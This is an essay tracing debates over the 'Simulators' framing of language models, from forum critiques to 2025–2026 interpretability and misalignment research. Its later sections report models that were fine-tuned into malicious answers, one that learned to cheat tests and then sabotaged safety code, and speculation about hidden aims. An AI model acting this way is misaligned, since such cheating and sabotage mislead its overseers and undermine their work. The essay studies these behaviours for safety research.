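This objection seems serious to me for medicine, because a model writing a paper from an imaginary future can describe a clinical trial but has to invent the patients' results. A good enough predictor might find the cure if existing knowledge already implies it. Otherwise the paper will contain plausible numbers that nobody measured. The objection is weaker for the alignment research proposals where the research consists of arguments, since readers can check an argument without trusting its author.

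### Does the danger move to the characters?

janus had argued that training gives GPT no reason to seek power. A commenter asked what this meant for the usual accounts of how AI could go wrong. The simulated agents might seek power, rapidly become capable in new areas, or try to break out of the simulation, but this seemed less worrying to the commenter than a network that did these things itself.

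That is reasonable when a person types the prompts and can delete a character at any time. If a program keeps feeding the model's output back to it and carries out the commands it writes, the character lasts as long as the program runs and can affect the world directly. A network with no goals would neither protect nor restrain the character.

janus had therefore listed the alignment of simulacra as a subject for later posts, covering what people can and should simulate and how they can control it. janus later named a related question among the work they still wanted to see, namely whether familiar failures such as deception and power-seeking could emerge in simulators or in systems built from them. A group that included people outside Conjecture also took up the theory. In *Simulator seminar sequence*, its members describe several months of seminars meant to find the theory's central structures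 and open problems.

### Ratings in place of reinforcement learning

Readers also wanted to know what RLHF does to a simulator. In December 2022, one alignment researcher argued on the Alignment Forum that conditioning was better than RLHF for the language models of the time. In conditioning, which borrows from the Decision Transformer, people rate many texts, and the developers put each rating in front of its text and train the model to predict the next token as usual. The model learns which texts tend to follow a high rating, so a user can put a high rating in the prompt and let the model continue.

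Conditioning on a top rating keeps much more of the model's variety than strong reinforcement learning does. Suppose a base model is equally likely to write two good stories, and the judge's scores for them differ by only 0.01. With the penalty weight of 0.001 that janus had reported for Anthropic, reinforcement learning run to completion would make the higher-scoring story e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. If the score is the logarithm of the chance of a top rating, conditioning on a top rating would make it only 1 per cent more likely. Real training stops before reaching such extremes, but the example shows how a tiny preference can eliminate a good text.

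Conditioning on ratings also has limits. The model learns what raters like, including false answers that persuade them. A user who asks for a rating higher than any in the data is again relying on behavior that was not tested in training.

janus, who had complained about the lost variety, wrote a post on it that helped to popularize the term mode collapse. It examined text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's instruction-following models, and at first blamed RLHF. janus then added a correction, because OpenAI had probably used a slightly different method on that model. The narrowing was real, but it could not serve as clean evidence about RLHF in particular.

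Prompt tuning, another way to steer a model, sounds like conditioning but works differently. The developer adds extra tokens with no fixed meaning and adjusts the numbers that represent them until the model behaves as desired. A commenter on *conditioning prompts and fine tuning*, a set of notes on how these methods relate, thought the name misleading. An ordinary prompt conditions the model on certain words in the text, but the adjusted numbers can't be read as words, so the method is closer to further training.

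### Conjecture's plan for human researchers

janus wanted to use base models for alignment research without first building a simulated world. They called the approach cyborgism, and described its aim as getting as much as possible to pass between human researchers and their AI tools. Loom was the obvious example of such a tool, with the person supplying the judgment and the model supplying ideas and possible lines of thought.

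The plan did not include fully automating the research, which janus expected to be more dangerous and, in the short term, less useful. When someone worried that Conjecture's work on tools would replace theoretical thinking, janus answered that the work required it, because the people building the tools had to be alignment researchers or work closely with them. If the work succeeded, janus expected to spend more time on theory than before.

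janus thought OpenAI's plan for speeding up alignment research almost certainly depended on RLHF, which produced models that followed literal instructions well. But janus wanted to steer models with any kind of text, such as the opening of a dialogue between two researchers who disagree, and found that instruction training made this harder, which is partly why janus preferred base models.

One critic wanted the designers of such tools to argue clearly that the tools would not distort research. janus replied that nobody could do this for any research method, with or without AI, and that doing so would solve a central part of the alignment problem. They proposed watching for distortions and designing the tools so that people would notice them. That is a fair answer about certainty, but the critic's worry is stronger for a tool that writes fluent arguments than for most other methods, since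 a researcher may adopt a bad idea simply because it reads well.

The evidence that the plan worked came mainly from personal experience. After ChatGPT came out, someone reported using it much like Google, Wikipedia or a word processor. janus replied that GPT-3 had been transformative for them, and that people who had benefited from janus's work were also indebted to GPT-3. The two had used different models and had very different amounts of practice, and neither had compared their experience with doing the same research without a model.

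janus also acknowledged that long sessions could affect the user. They had felt the barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text disappear, and had designed interfaces to encourage this. Seeing several continuations at once had the incidental benefit of making them less emotionally attached to any one character.

### Scott Alexander's summary

The essay's length and forum jargon kept many people from reading it. One blogger sent it to friends, decided it was too dense and roundabout for them, and wrote a shorter version. A much larger audience learned of the idea in January 2023, when Scott Alexander summarized it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. According to the *Janus* page in an index of the blog, he had first written about janus on 19 September 2022.

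ChatGPT was two months old by then, and most new users had never seen a base model. Alexander asked them to recall early 2022, when GPT might respond to a direct request for a poem about trees with something else entirely. He repeated the comparison between GPT and physics, which could be called a genie only by someone whose sole wish was for things to obey its laws.

His main addition concerned ChatGPT. He had thought that RLHF turned the simulator into something like an oracle or a genie. After reading nostalgebraist, he concluded that ChatGPT was still a simulator, but one that now played a single character, the "Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant". He reasoned that ChatGPT would say it was Darth Vader if OpenAI had rewarded it for saying so, and he therefore gave its statement that it is a machine learning model no more weight than a statement that it is Vader. He was right that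 the reward could produce either sentence. But the network may still have information about what it is, because a reward can also favor a sentence that the network has other grounds to predict.

Alexander was more confident than janus about the model's lack of goals. He wrote that a person who had to predict the text of a manuscript in Oxford might phone the librarian but GPT would not, and he didn't expect this to change however good later versions became. janus had made the claim only for a model that had learned the aim its training rewarded, and had left open whether real models would learn it.

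Alexander saw two main ways for a simulator to become dangerous. Training could give it a character with bad goals, or with good goals taken too far, such as an assistant that seizes power to help people who don't want its help. An innocent question could also call up a dangerous character. Somebody who asks for the best way to get paperclips might get an answer from a simulated AI that cares only about paperclips, including code to run. Alexander wasn't sure that the simulator idea helped with either problem beyond what people already knew about agents, and he suspected that its hopeful side repeated the old case for tool AI.

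Scott Alexander ended with a speculation about people, which he half apologized for. He suggested that a baby learns to predict the world, and that its parents' rewards and punishments then teach it to play a pleasing character, in his case one called Scott, with coherent beliefs and a good opinion of itself. After enough years, he speculated, the person forgets that it is a character.

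## The first critiques: "predictor" against "simulator"

The first objections to "Simulators" were to the word "simulator". Some readers thought it suggests precision. A flight simulator calculates the lift on a wing from equations that engineers have checked against real aircraft, whereas GPT guesses how a text might continue. Another commenter preferred "GPT currently produces simulations" to "GPT is a simulator", because "is a simulator" implies that somebody knows how the network works inside and that no hidden aim will ever make it behave differently. The preferred wording describes only the text GPT has written so far. janus had covered this point by assuming inner alignment, but people who use the name seldom mention that assumption.

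Longer criticisms followed from the end of 2022, and most of the critics wanted to say "predictor" instead.

### Barnes's list of confusions

*Simulator framing and confusions about LLMs*, by Beth Barnes, appeared around the start of 2023, and another post had linked to it by 31 January. Barnes led a team that tested language models for dangerous abilities and later became the organization METR. She called the post rough and said she might be "horrendously uncharitable", since she wasn't sure that anyone held the views she described or that the essay had caused them. She doubted that the simulator idea added much to saying that the model predicts "what token would appear next in the training data", given the tokens it has read. She thought people should focus on what exactly the training data contain, rather than on simulating the world in general.

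Some people Barnes had met, reasoning about perfect predictors, suggested that a hacker with a good enough model could get a computer's secrets without breaking in. He could prompt the model with the start of a session on that machine and read the secrets in the continuation. Barnes answered that the correct continuation is undefined unless the training data contained that exact text. The nearest thing to one is whatever would have followed if somebody had put the text into the training data, and that may not be the truth. If the prompt asks for the result of an experiment too expensive for anyone to have run, the best prediction may be an invented result, because only somebody making it up would have written such a passage. She also thought that by the time a model could produce a particular machine's real passwords, the world would have changed too much for the case to be worth planning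 for.

Others talked as if current models simulated physics and used the simulation to work out the next token. Barnes thought this was a bad description of any existing or near-future model.

Barnes had a more practical complaint about made-up answers. In her example, the prompt introduces a blog post about language models titled "The Future Of NLP" and asks what the post says about the history of the field. The prompt doesn't include the post, but the model answers that it mentions decades of rapid progress. Barnes called this offscreen text hallucination. She suspected that it came partly from training documents that had lost an image or a block of text during processing, so the model had read many discussions of missing passages. One commenter said he would have done the same as the model, because a bare title looks like an invitation to invent the post. That's fair for this prompt, but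 it doesn't help someone who gets a confident summary of a page their program failed to download.

An enthusiast for simulators had told Barnes that no training could teach a model to tell a real passage from an imagined one, because it is simulating somebody browsing a page in both cases. Barnes thought this was wrong because the network works differently inside when it copies a quotation from earlier in the prompt than when it invents one, and it would be surprising if no method could detect the difference. Someone who recognized himself in the story replied that he had misunderstood which mistake she meant, though he still doubted that it differed in kind from other hallucinations. The enthusiast's argument treats a description of the text, in which a person is browsing, as a description of the computation.

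Barnes also expected long rollouts to go wrong fairly quickly, because errors accumulate and the text stops resembling the training data. A more capable model may also detect that the text came from a model, and might then imitate older language models, whose writing is on the web. Someone replied that janus's long simulations had involved a good deal of human pruning and editing, as Loom users would expect.

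The post's remaining points were about short-sightedness and the difference between a model and its characters. Barnes admitted that she had once missed the point janus made to Jermyn about preparing for later tokens. A commenter called porby wrote that GPT is short-sighted in its actions but not in its perception. Another commenter gave an example of preparing for later tokens. When a story mentions Captain Ames, one part of the network stores a note at "Ames" that the previous word was "Captain". The note is of little use for predicting the word after "Ames". When "Captain" appears again a page later, another part finds the matching note and predicts "Ames".

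Barnes's last and more serious worry was that a simulated agent might accidentally cross the wide gap janus had described between the simulator and its agents. A model that knows a lot about language models could consider the hypothesis that the text it is reading comes from a language model trying to predict its training data as accurately as possible. If that hypothesis improved the model's guesses by helping it reason about which kinds of documents get into a training set, training would strengthen the hypothesis. A simulated character that cares about prediction would then be doing the predicting. Barnes called this speculative and didn't know whether the gain would be worth the computation. But it is a specific way that GPT could come to have the hidden aim janus had left as an open question, and if it happened, it would undermine the argument that GPT is role-play with no player.

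The main reply was that the essay had still replaced worse ways of thinking about language models. One reader who otherwise liked Barnes's post said the essay's chief value was to push back against people who treated GPT-3 as a rational agent. The essay also answered those who called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that string likely words together without understanding them, by explaining how training on the next token could lead to a detailed model of the world. And it included the fact that the tokens come from a great many different writers, which "predicts the next token" leaves out. Barnes could have accepted all of this, since the many writers are in the training data she wanted people to think about. But her wording is unlikely to lead someone who has never used a base model to expect characters that vanish when the scene changes.

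### Greenblatt's two problems

On 17 February 2023 the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* (2023) that people should probably stop using the word ‘simulator’. He agreed with janus that the terms ‘agent’, ‘oracle’, ‘tool’ and ‘genie’ don't fit models trained by prediction, and said his own arguments were not conclusive.

Greenblatt first objected that a language model doesn't run one simulation of anything. His example was a prompt that begins a news story, datelined New York, in which people have seen Senator John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. From a few quick samples, he estimated that code-davinci-002 gave a probability of about 90 per cent that the story came from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. Even after many more tokens had settled which newspaper it was, the model would presumably still be unable to identify the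 writer or the date. Its prediction therefore covers all the people who might have written the text, weighted by how likely each one is.

Some invented figures show what the objection covers. Suppose an *Onion* writer would quote a customer in the next sentence 60 per cent of the time, and an ordinary reporter 10 per cent of the time. The model should give the quotation a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55, which is neither writer's figure. A simulation of one writer would give 0.6 or 0.1. For a whole rollout, though, the difference disappears. If the predictions are perfect, the probability of a complete text is

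P(text) = Σ P(writer) × P(text | writer)

Sampling this way is the same as drawing one writer at random, with odds of nine to one, and letting that person write the whole piece. Each sampled sentence makes one writer more likely, so the finished story reads like the work of one particular person. Greenblatt was therefore right about a single prediction, but janus had used "simulation" to describe the whole rollout.

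A commenter on *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* replied that he had always pictured a spread of possible worlds that narrows as the text grows. Greenblatt agreed that this was the correct reading of *Simulators*, but thought it didn't match what people normally mean by simulation. He apologized for making "such a narrow pedantic point" and conceded that *Simulators* had probably improved thinking on LessWrong on average.

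Greenblatt's other, more substantial argument is that a system can be very good at prediction and very bad at generating plausible text. The post's example is a language model with an extra token in its vocabulary that never occurs in real text. Until the token appears, the model gives it a probability of 1 per cent at every step and scales the other probabilities down to make room. Once it has appeared, the model gives it a probability of 100 per cent at every later step. On real text, this raises the model's loss by only −ln 0.99, or about 0.010 nats per token. (The post gives 0.101, with the decimal point in the wrong place.) Yet half of the model's rollouts contain the token within 69 steps, and 99.996 per cent contain it within 1,000. After that, they only repeat the token.

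Log loss measures only how much probability a model gives to texts that people have written, not how it distributes the rest. A perfect model has none left over, so its rollouts match the data exactly, as the derivation in janus's favor shows. Every real model has some, and a small amount at each step is enough to make most long rollouts unlike any real text.

### Primes, hashes and a harder task than writing

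In April 2023 Yudkowsky made a related point in "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators", with an example that shows more vividly how predicting text can be harder than writing it. Somewhere on the web there is probably a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes, such as "2,021 = 43 × 47". The writer can easily produce this line by picking 43 and 47 and multiplying them, but a predictor that has read only "2,021 =" has to find the factors.

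A predictor can factor small products, but the difficulty grows very fast with size. In 2020, researchers factored a 250-digit product of two primes using the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing on one processor core, whereas multiplying the primes takes a tiny fraction of a second. If a line of text gives such a product followed by its factors, a predictor that could factor it would have no loss on the first prime, while one that couldn't would have to spread its probability over something like 10¹²² candidates, for a loss of about 280 nats. Training therefore strongly rewards factoring, a skill the person who wrote the line didn't need because they could start with the primes and multiply them.

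Yudkowsky concluded that human intelligence doesn't limit what a system can learn from prediction, because predicting a text perfectly may require being cleverer than whoever produced it. His second example was pairs of a hash and its plaintext. A hash is a scrambled code that a computer can calculate quickly from a text, but that nobody can feasibly reverse. He also thought that prediction is harder than a GAN's task, since a GAN only has to produce typical examples, so it can choose the plaintext first and then calculate the hash.

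GPT can't factor such numbers, and he didn't claim it could. His example supports Greenblatt's because of this inability. When a model writes its own list of 250-digit products, it has to write each product before its factors, one token at a time. Fewer than one in 100,000 numbers of that length is the product of two primes of equal length, so the model will nearly always write a number with no such factors, followed by two "factors" that don't multiply to it. A reader with a computer can spot the error at once.

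Greenblatt took this further with an example using hashes. Suppose every training text begins with 30 tokens that are the hash of the next 30. A network might be able to check whether the hash matches without being able to generate a matching pair. The hash would always match in training text but almost never in text the network generated, so a mismatch would reliably mark the text as generated. After a mismatch, the network could do anything without affecting its training loss. Web text is unlikely to contain such a clear signal, but GPT-3's occasional remark, after a long repetition, that a language model must have written the text suggests that weaker signals exist.

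Greenblatt observed that models of the time, sampled at a temperature of 1, often fell into repetitive loops that would be extremely unlikely in real text, though he wasn't sure he was interpreting this correctly. He expected rollouts of more than a few thousand tokens to stay easy to tell from real text for a very long time. The assistants of 2026 write much longer documents without looping, but this doesn't refute him, because their developers have trained them on their own rollouts, and training on prediction alone doesn't provide that feedback.

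### Is the state the text or the world?

Evan Hubinger basically agreed with Greenblatt, and said that he and his co-authors had written about "predictive models" in their paper on conditioning for such reasons. But he thought the two camps were using different names for the same thing, and suggested renaming the forum's "Simulator Theory" tag. Another commenter, LawrenceC, defended "simulator" because it distinguishes the network from the characters, whereas "prediction" can lead people to ask whether GPT is an agent that wants to minimize its prediction error, the confusion janus had tried to remove.

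Charlie Steiner thought the biggest danger of "simulator" was that people took it to mean a simulation of physical reality. He preferred to treat the text itself as the state that GPT's rules change. Greenblatt found this true but trivial. In physics, the present positions and speeds of the planets are enough to predict their next ones without knowing their history, which is called the Markov property. In text, the next token depends on everything so far. Calling the entire history "the state" restores the property, but this works for every process, so it doesn't distinguish GPT from anything else. Steiner mostly agreed, and conceded that characters don't exist purely in the text either, since a reader has to infer them.

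LawrenceC doubted that janus had meant only the text, because the essay discusses simulated realities at length. He blamed the misunderstandings on the essay's vocabulary. The word "physics" appears 47 times, and only the first few uses make clear that it is a metaphor.

### The reviews a year later

At the end of 2023, "Simulators" came up in LessWrong's annual vote on the best posts of an earlier year, for which users also write reviews. Oliver Habryka (habryka), who runs the site, wrote that he had thought about the essay a great deal and judged its core thesis to be wrong. He took a simulator to be something that predicts a system by working out how it changes from one moment to the next and applying that rule until it reaches the time of interest. He saw no reason to think that GPT-4 does this when it completes a sum, answers a hard geography question, or predicts the plaintext that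 follows a hash. The person who posted the hash had the plaintext first and reversed the order when pasting, so simulating that person's actions step by step doesn't help a predictor that lacks the plaintext.

He compared GPT to a film actor, who thinks about the historical period, notices that a scene will be hard to perform, and may use his own knowledge to solve a problem before working out how the character would have reached the answer. The actor imitates the character, but most of his thinking isn't a simulation of that character.

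habryka's other charge was that the essay had misled people. He had seen readers conclude from it that:

- base models can't have any awareness of their own situation;
- language models can't become superhuman at a task, because they only simulate human thinking, though by then they had done so on some tasks;
- developers can safely make models as large as they like, because the result will only be a more faithful simulation.

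None of these conclusions follows from the essay, which allows for characters with dangerous goals and limits their skill only by the model's own power. But a reader who remembered only that GPT simulates people could easily have drawn all three.

Zack M. Davis (a LessWrong writer, not the computer scientist Ernest Davis) replied that habryka had missed the point. He agreed that language models are predictors and probably don't work by stepping a simulation forward, and he was happy to call the training goal a "prediction objective". He also said that janus should perhaps have picked a word other than "simulator". But he thought the important point was that fitting a program to the whole internet had copied intelligence out of data, which would have sounded absurd when Bostrom published his list of castes in 2014.

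habryka answered that many sentences in the essay make no sense without a process that moves through time. Steiner and others replied that the writing of the text is that process, and that the essay says almost nothing about how the network chooses each token. Steiner set out pairs of correct and mistaken readings. "GPT can simulate a lot of different humans" correctly means that the rules GPT has learned can keep up text like that of many different people. It doesn't mean that a conscious copy of a person is thinking inside and having its thoughts turned into words.

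habryka then asked what such a thin claim could predict, since AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, also steps through possible games. Steiner replied that nobody can give AlphaZero the first twenty moves of a game by the world champion Magnus Carlsen and have it go on playing like Carlsen.

Another reviewer thought the essay supported a rule of thumb for predicting a base model, which was to work out which real process most probably produced the text so far and guess what that process would write next. He knew that this fails for large primes but thought it a good first approximation. habryka found it nearly as useless as predicting AlphaZero by looking for the move most likely to win, because it only restates the training task. He also pointed out that no real process has knowledge as broad as a current model's. The reviewer, who had base models in mind, replied that it is hard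 to get one to combine kinds of knowledge that seldom go together in one writer. By the end, habryka accepted that his complaints did not apply to this reviewer, who in turn agreed that the site's summary of simulator theory was a clear overclaim in saying that models learn "the mechanics underlying our world".

habryka's reading had some basis outside the forum's summary too. Bereska and Gavves's simulator hypothesis, that strong enough training makes a model simulate the processes behind a text, is very close to the claim that he was attacking and that janus's defenders said nobody had made.

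Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, complained that the idea explains too little. He argued that saying GPT-4 wrote a sentence because it was simulating someone who would say it gives a false sense of understanding. He also cited the reversal curse, a 2023 finding that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer when asked what B is. He thought that a clever being inside the model, choosing what to simulate, would have remembered the fact in both directions. Others objected that people also find a foreign word easier to translate in one direction than the other, and that the essay hadn't proposed any such being. Turner did credit janus with exposing how badly earlier writers had failed to anticipate this kind of system. *llms cannot usefully be moral patients*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, stated that nobody seemed to have disagreed with the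 essay. A commenter pointed to the objections from habryka and Turner.

nostalgebraist, who had come to value the essay for naming a common mistake, was puzzled that the mistake persisted. People upvoted his comments whenever he pointed out that they weren't thinking of GPT as a simulator, then went back to discussing it as a single mind that might be racist or hungry for power. He suspected that researchers were so afraid of treating AI as human that they overlooked the plainest danger, which is that a good imitation of people may do bad things for ordinary human reasons.

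In a review of their own essay, "Simulators", janus wrote that people who found it controversial had mostly misunderstood it, although some had "correctly hallucinated" things that janus did believe. Janus was tired of defending the essay, because its ideas were mostly two years old when it came out and could have taken many other forms. They still wanted someone to make the comparison with physics more exact, including where it fails, and said they would count it as an abysmal failure if "Simulators" became their most significant contribution. Elsewhere janus wrote, about the choice of words, "Predictors are (with a sampling loop) simulators!"

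### Three claims under one name

That line is correct about the output text. Much of the disagreement arose because people used "GPT is a simulator" to make three different claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | What it says | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| About outputs | People can understand and predict a model's text by asking what character or process it portrays | Behavior that no character explains |
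| About training | The training goal rewards matching the data's probabilities, not reaching results in the world | Training that scores the model on results |
| About mechanism | The network finds the next token by running a model of the writer forward | Internal steps unlike anything the writer would do |

janus argued for the first two, Barnes and Greenblatt mostly warned people against sliding from there to the third, and habryka attacked the third. Research from 2025 and 2026 bears on each of them, although most of it uses assistants instead of the base models that the essay was about.

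### Outputs: a lesson in bad code

The most striking support for the claim about outputs came from an accidental finding. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked it eight selected questions on other topics. About a fifth of its answers were malicious or extreme, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. When the researchers used the same insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class, the model's answers on other topics did not change in this way.

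The code was identical in both versions, so bad code alone can't explain the result, but a difference in character can. Somebody who hides security holes in a stranger's program probably means harm in other ways too, while somebody who writes them for a teacher is being helpful. Anyone who asked what sort of person writes like this would have had a fair chance of predicting both results. But the new character was inconsistent, since most of its answers to the same questions were still harmless.

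The claim fits models trained with reinforcement learning less well. In tests that OpenAI and Apollo Research ran on o3, the model's written reasoning used ordinary words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in senses that human writers don't give them. Rewarding correct final answers does little to make the reasoning resemble human writing, so asking which human writer would produce these passages doesn't help explain them.

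### Training: rewards that teach a character

The claim about training stops holding once developers reward a model for results. A commenter on Greenblatt's post anticipated this in 2023. He thought that ChatGPT was a perfectly good oracle, but that its numbers no longer represented probabilities and were something more like how good each token was according to its later training. He feared that the small amount of later data would teach strange lessons. For example, a model often corrected for offensive language might rank a racial slur as worse than cutting off somebody's hand.

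The first stage of training still seems to affect what the later rewards teach. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test report success without solving the problem, and then trained it with rewards on real tasks where such cheating worked. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. In one test, it tried to weaken code meant for safety research 12 per cent of the time. When the researchers added a line to the training prompts saying that cheating was acceptable here, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehavior went away.

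The reward was the same in both cases and only the meaning of the act had changed, which is hard to explain if rewards simply strengthen whatever earned them. It makes sense if the model had already learned from human writing that people who cheat against instructions tend to do other bad things, while people who cheat with permission don't. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah, also at Anthropic, proposed a general version, in which prediction teaches a model to simulate many characters and further training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. This is Scott Alexander's account of ChatGPT, now supported by experiments. They left open whether the character accounts for everything the assistant does or whether something else in the network has its own aims.

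Some of the same results also fit an explanation that involves no character. The network may use the same internal features for many kinds of harmful text, so training that strengthens them for code also strengthens them for advice. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to look inside the network.

### Mechanism: directions for character, shortcuts for sums

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared the internal activity of GPT-4o before and after harmful narrow training and found several features that had grown stronger. The feature that best controlled the bad behavior was most active, in ordinary text, on quotations from morally dubious characters. Artificially increasing it made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it improved the behavior of a misbehaving model. Training the misbehaving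 model on a few hundred harmless answers also restored good behavior.

Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, found similar directions for evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up in two smaller open models. They recorded a network's internal numbers while it showed a trait and while it didn't, and used the difference as the direction for that trait. Adding the difference to the network's internal numbers produced the trait, and shifts along that direction during further training predicted how the model's character would change.

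Christina Lu, Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2026) then mapped 275 characters inside three open models in *The Assistant Axis*. The characters differed mainly along one direction, their closeness to the usual assistant. The base models, which had not yet been trained to be assistants, had a similar direction, associated with helpful human types such as consultants and coaches.

These results show that the network represents something like character, and that changing this representation changes what the model writes. That is much more than janus's defenders needed, since they had said that the essay makes almost no claim about what happens inside the network. The results also favor the explanation based on character over the one based on shared harmful features, but not conclusively, because a feature for villains' speech is a property of text as well as of a villain.

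None of this shows that the network runs a person's mind forward one step at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) gives a clear counterexample in its account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out that its last digit must be 5, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. Its explanation is a good prediction of what a person would write, but its calculation was nothing like that person's. Demski had suspected the same of GPT-3's puns in 2020. Habryka's comparison to an actor, who works out the answer his own way and then gives the character's lines, describes the model's behavior better than the idea that it simulates the person.
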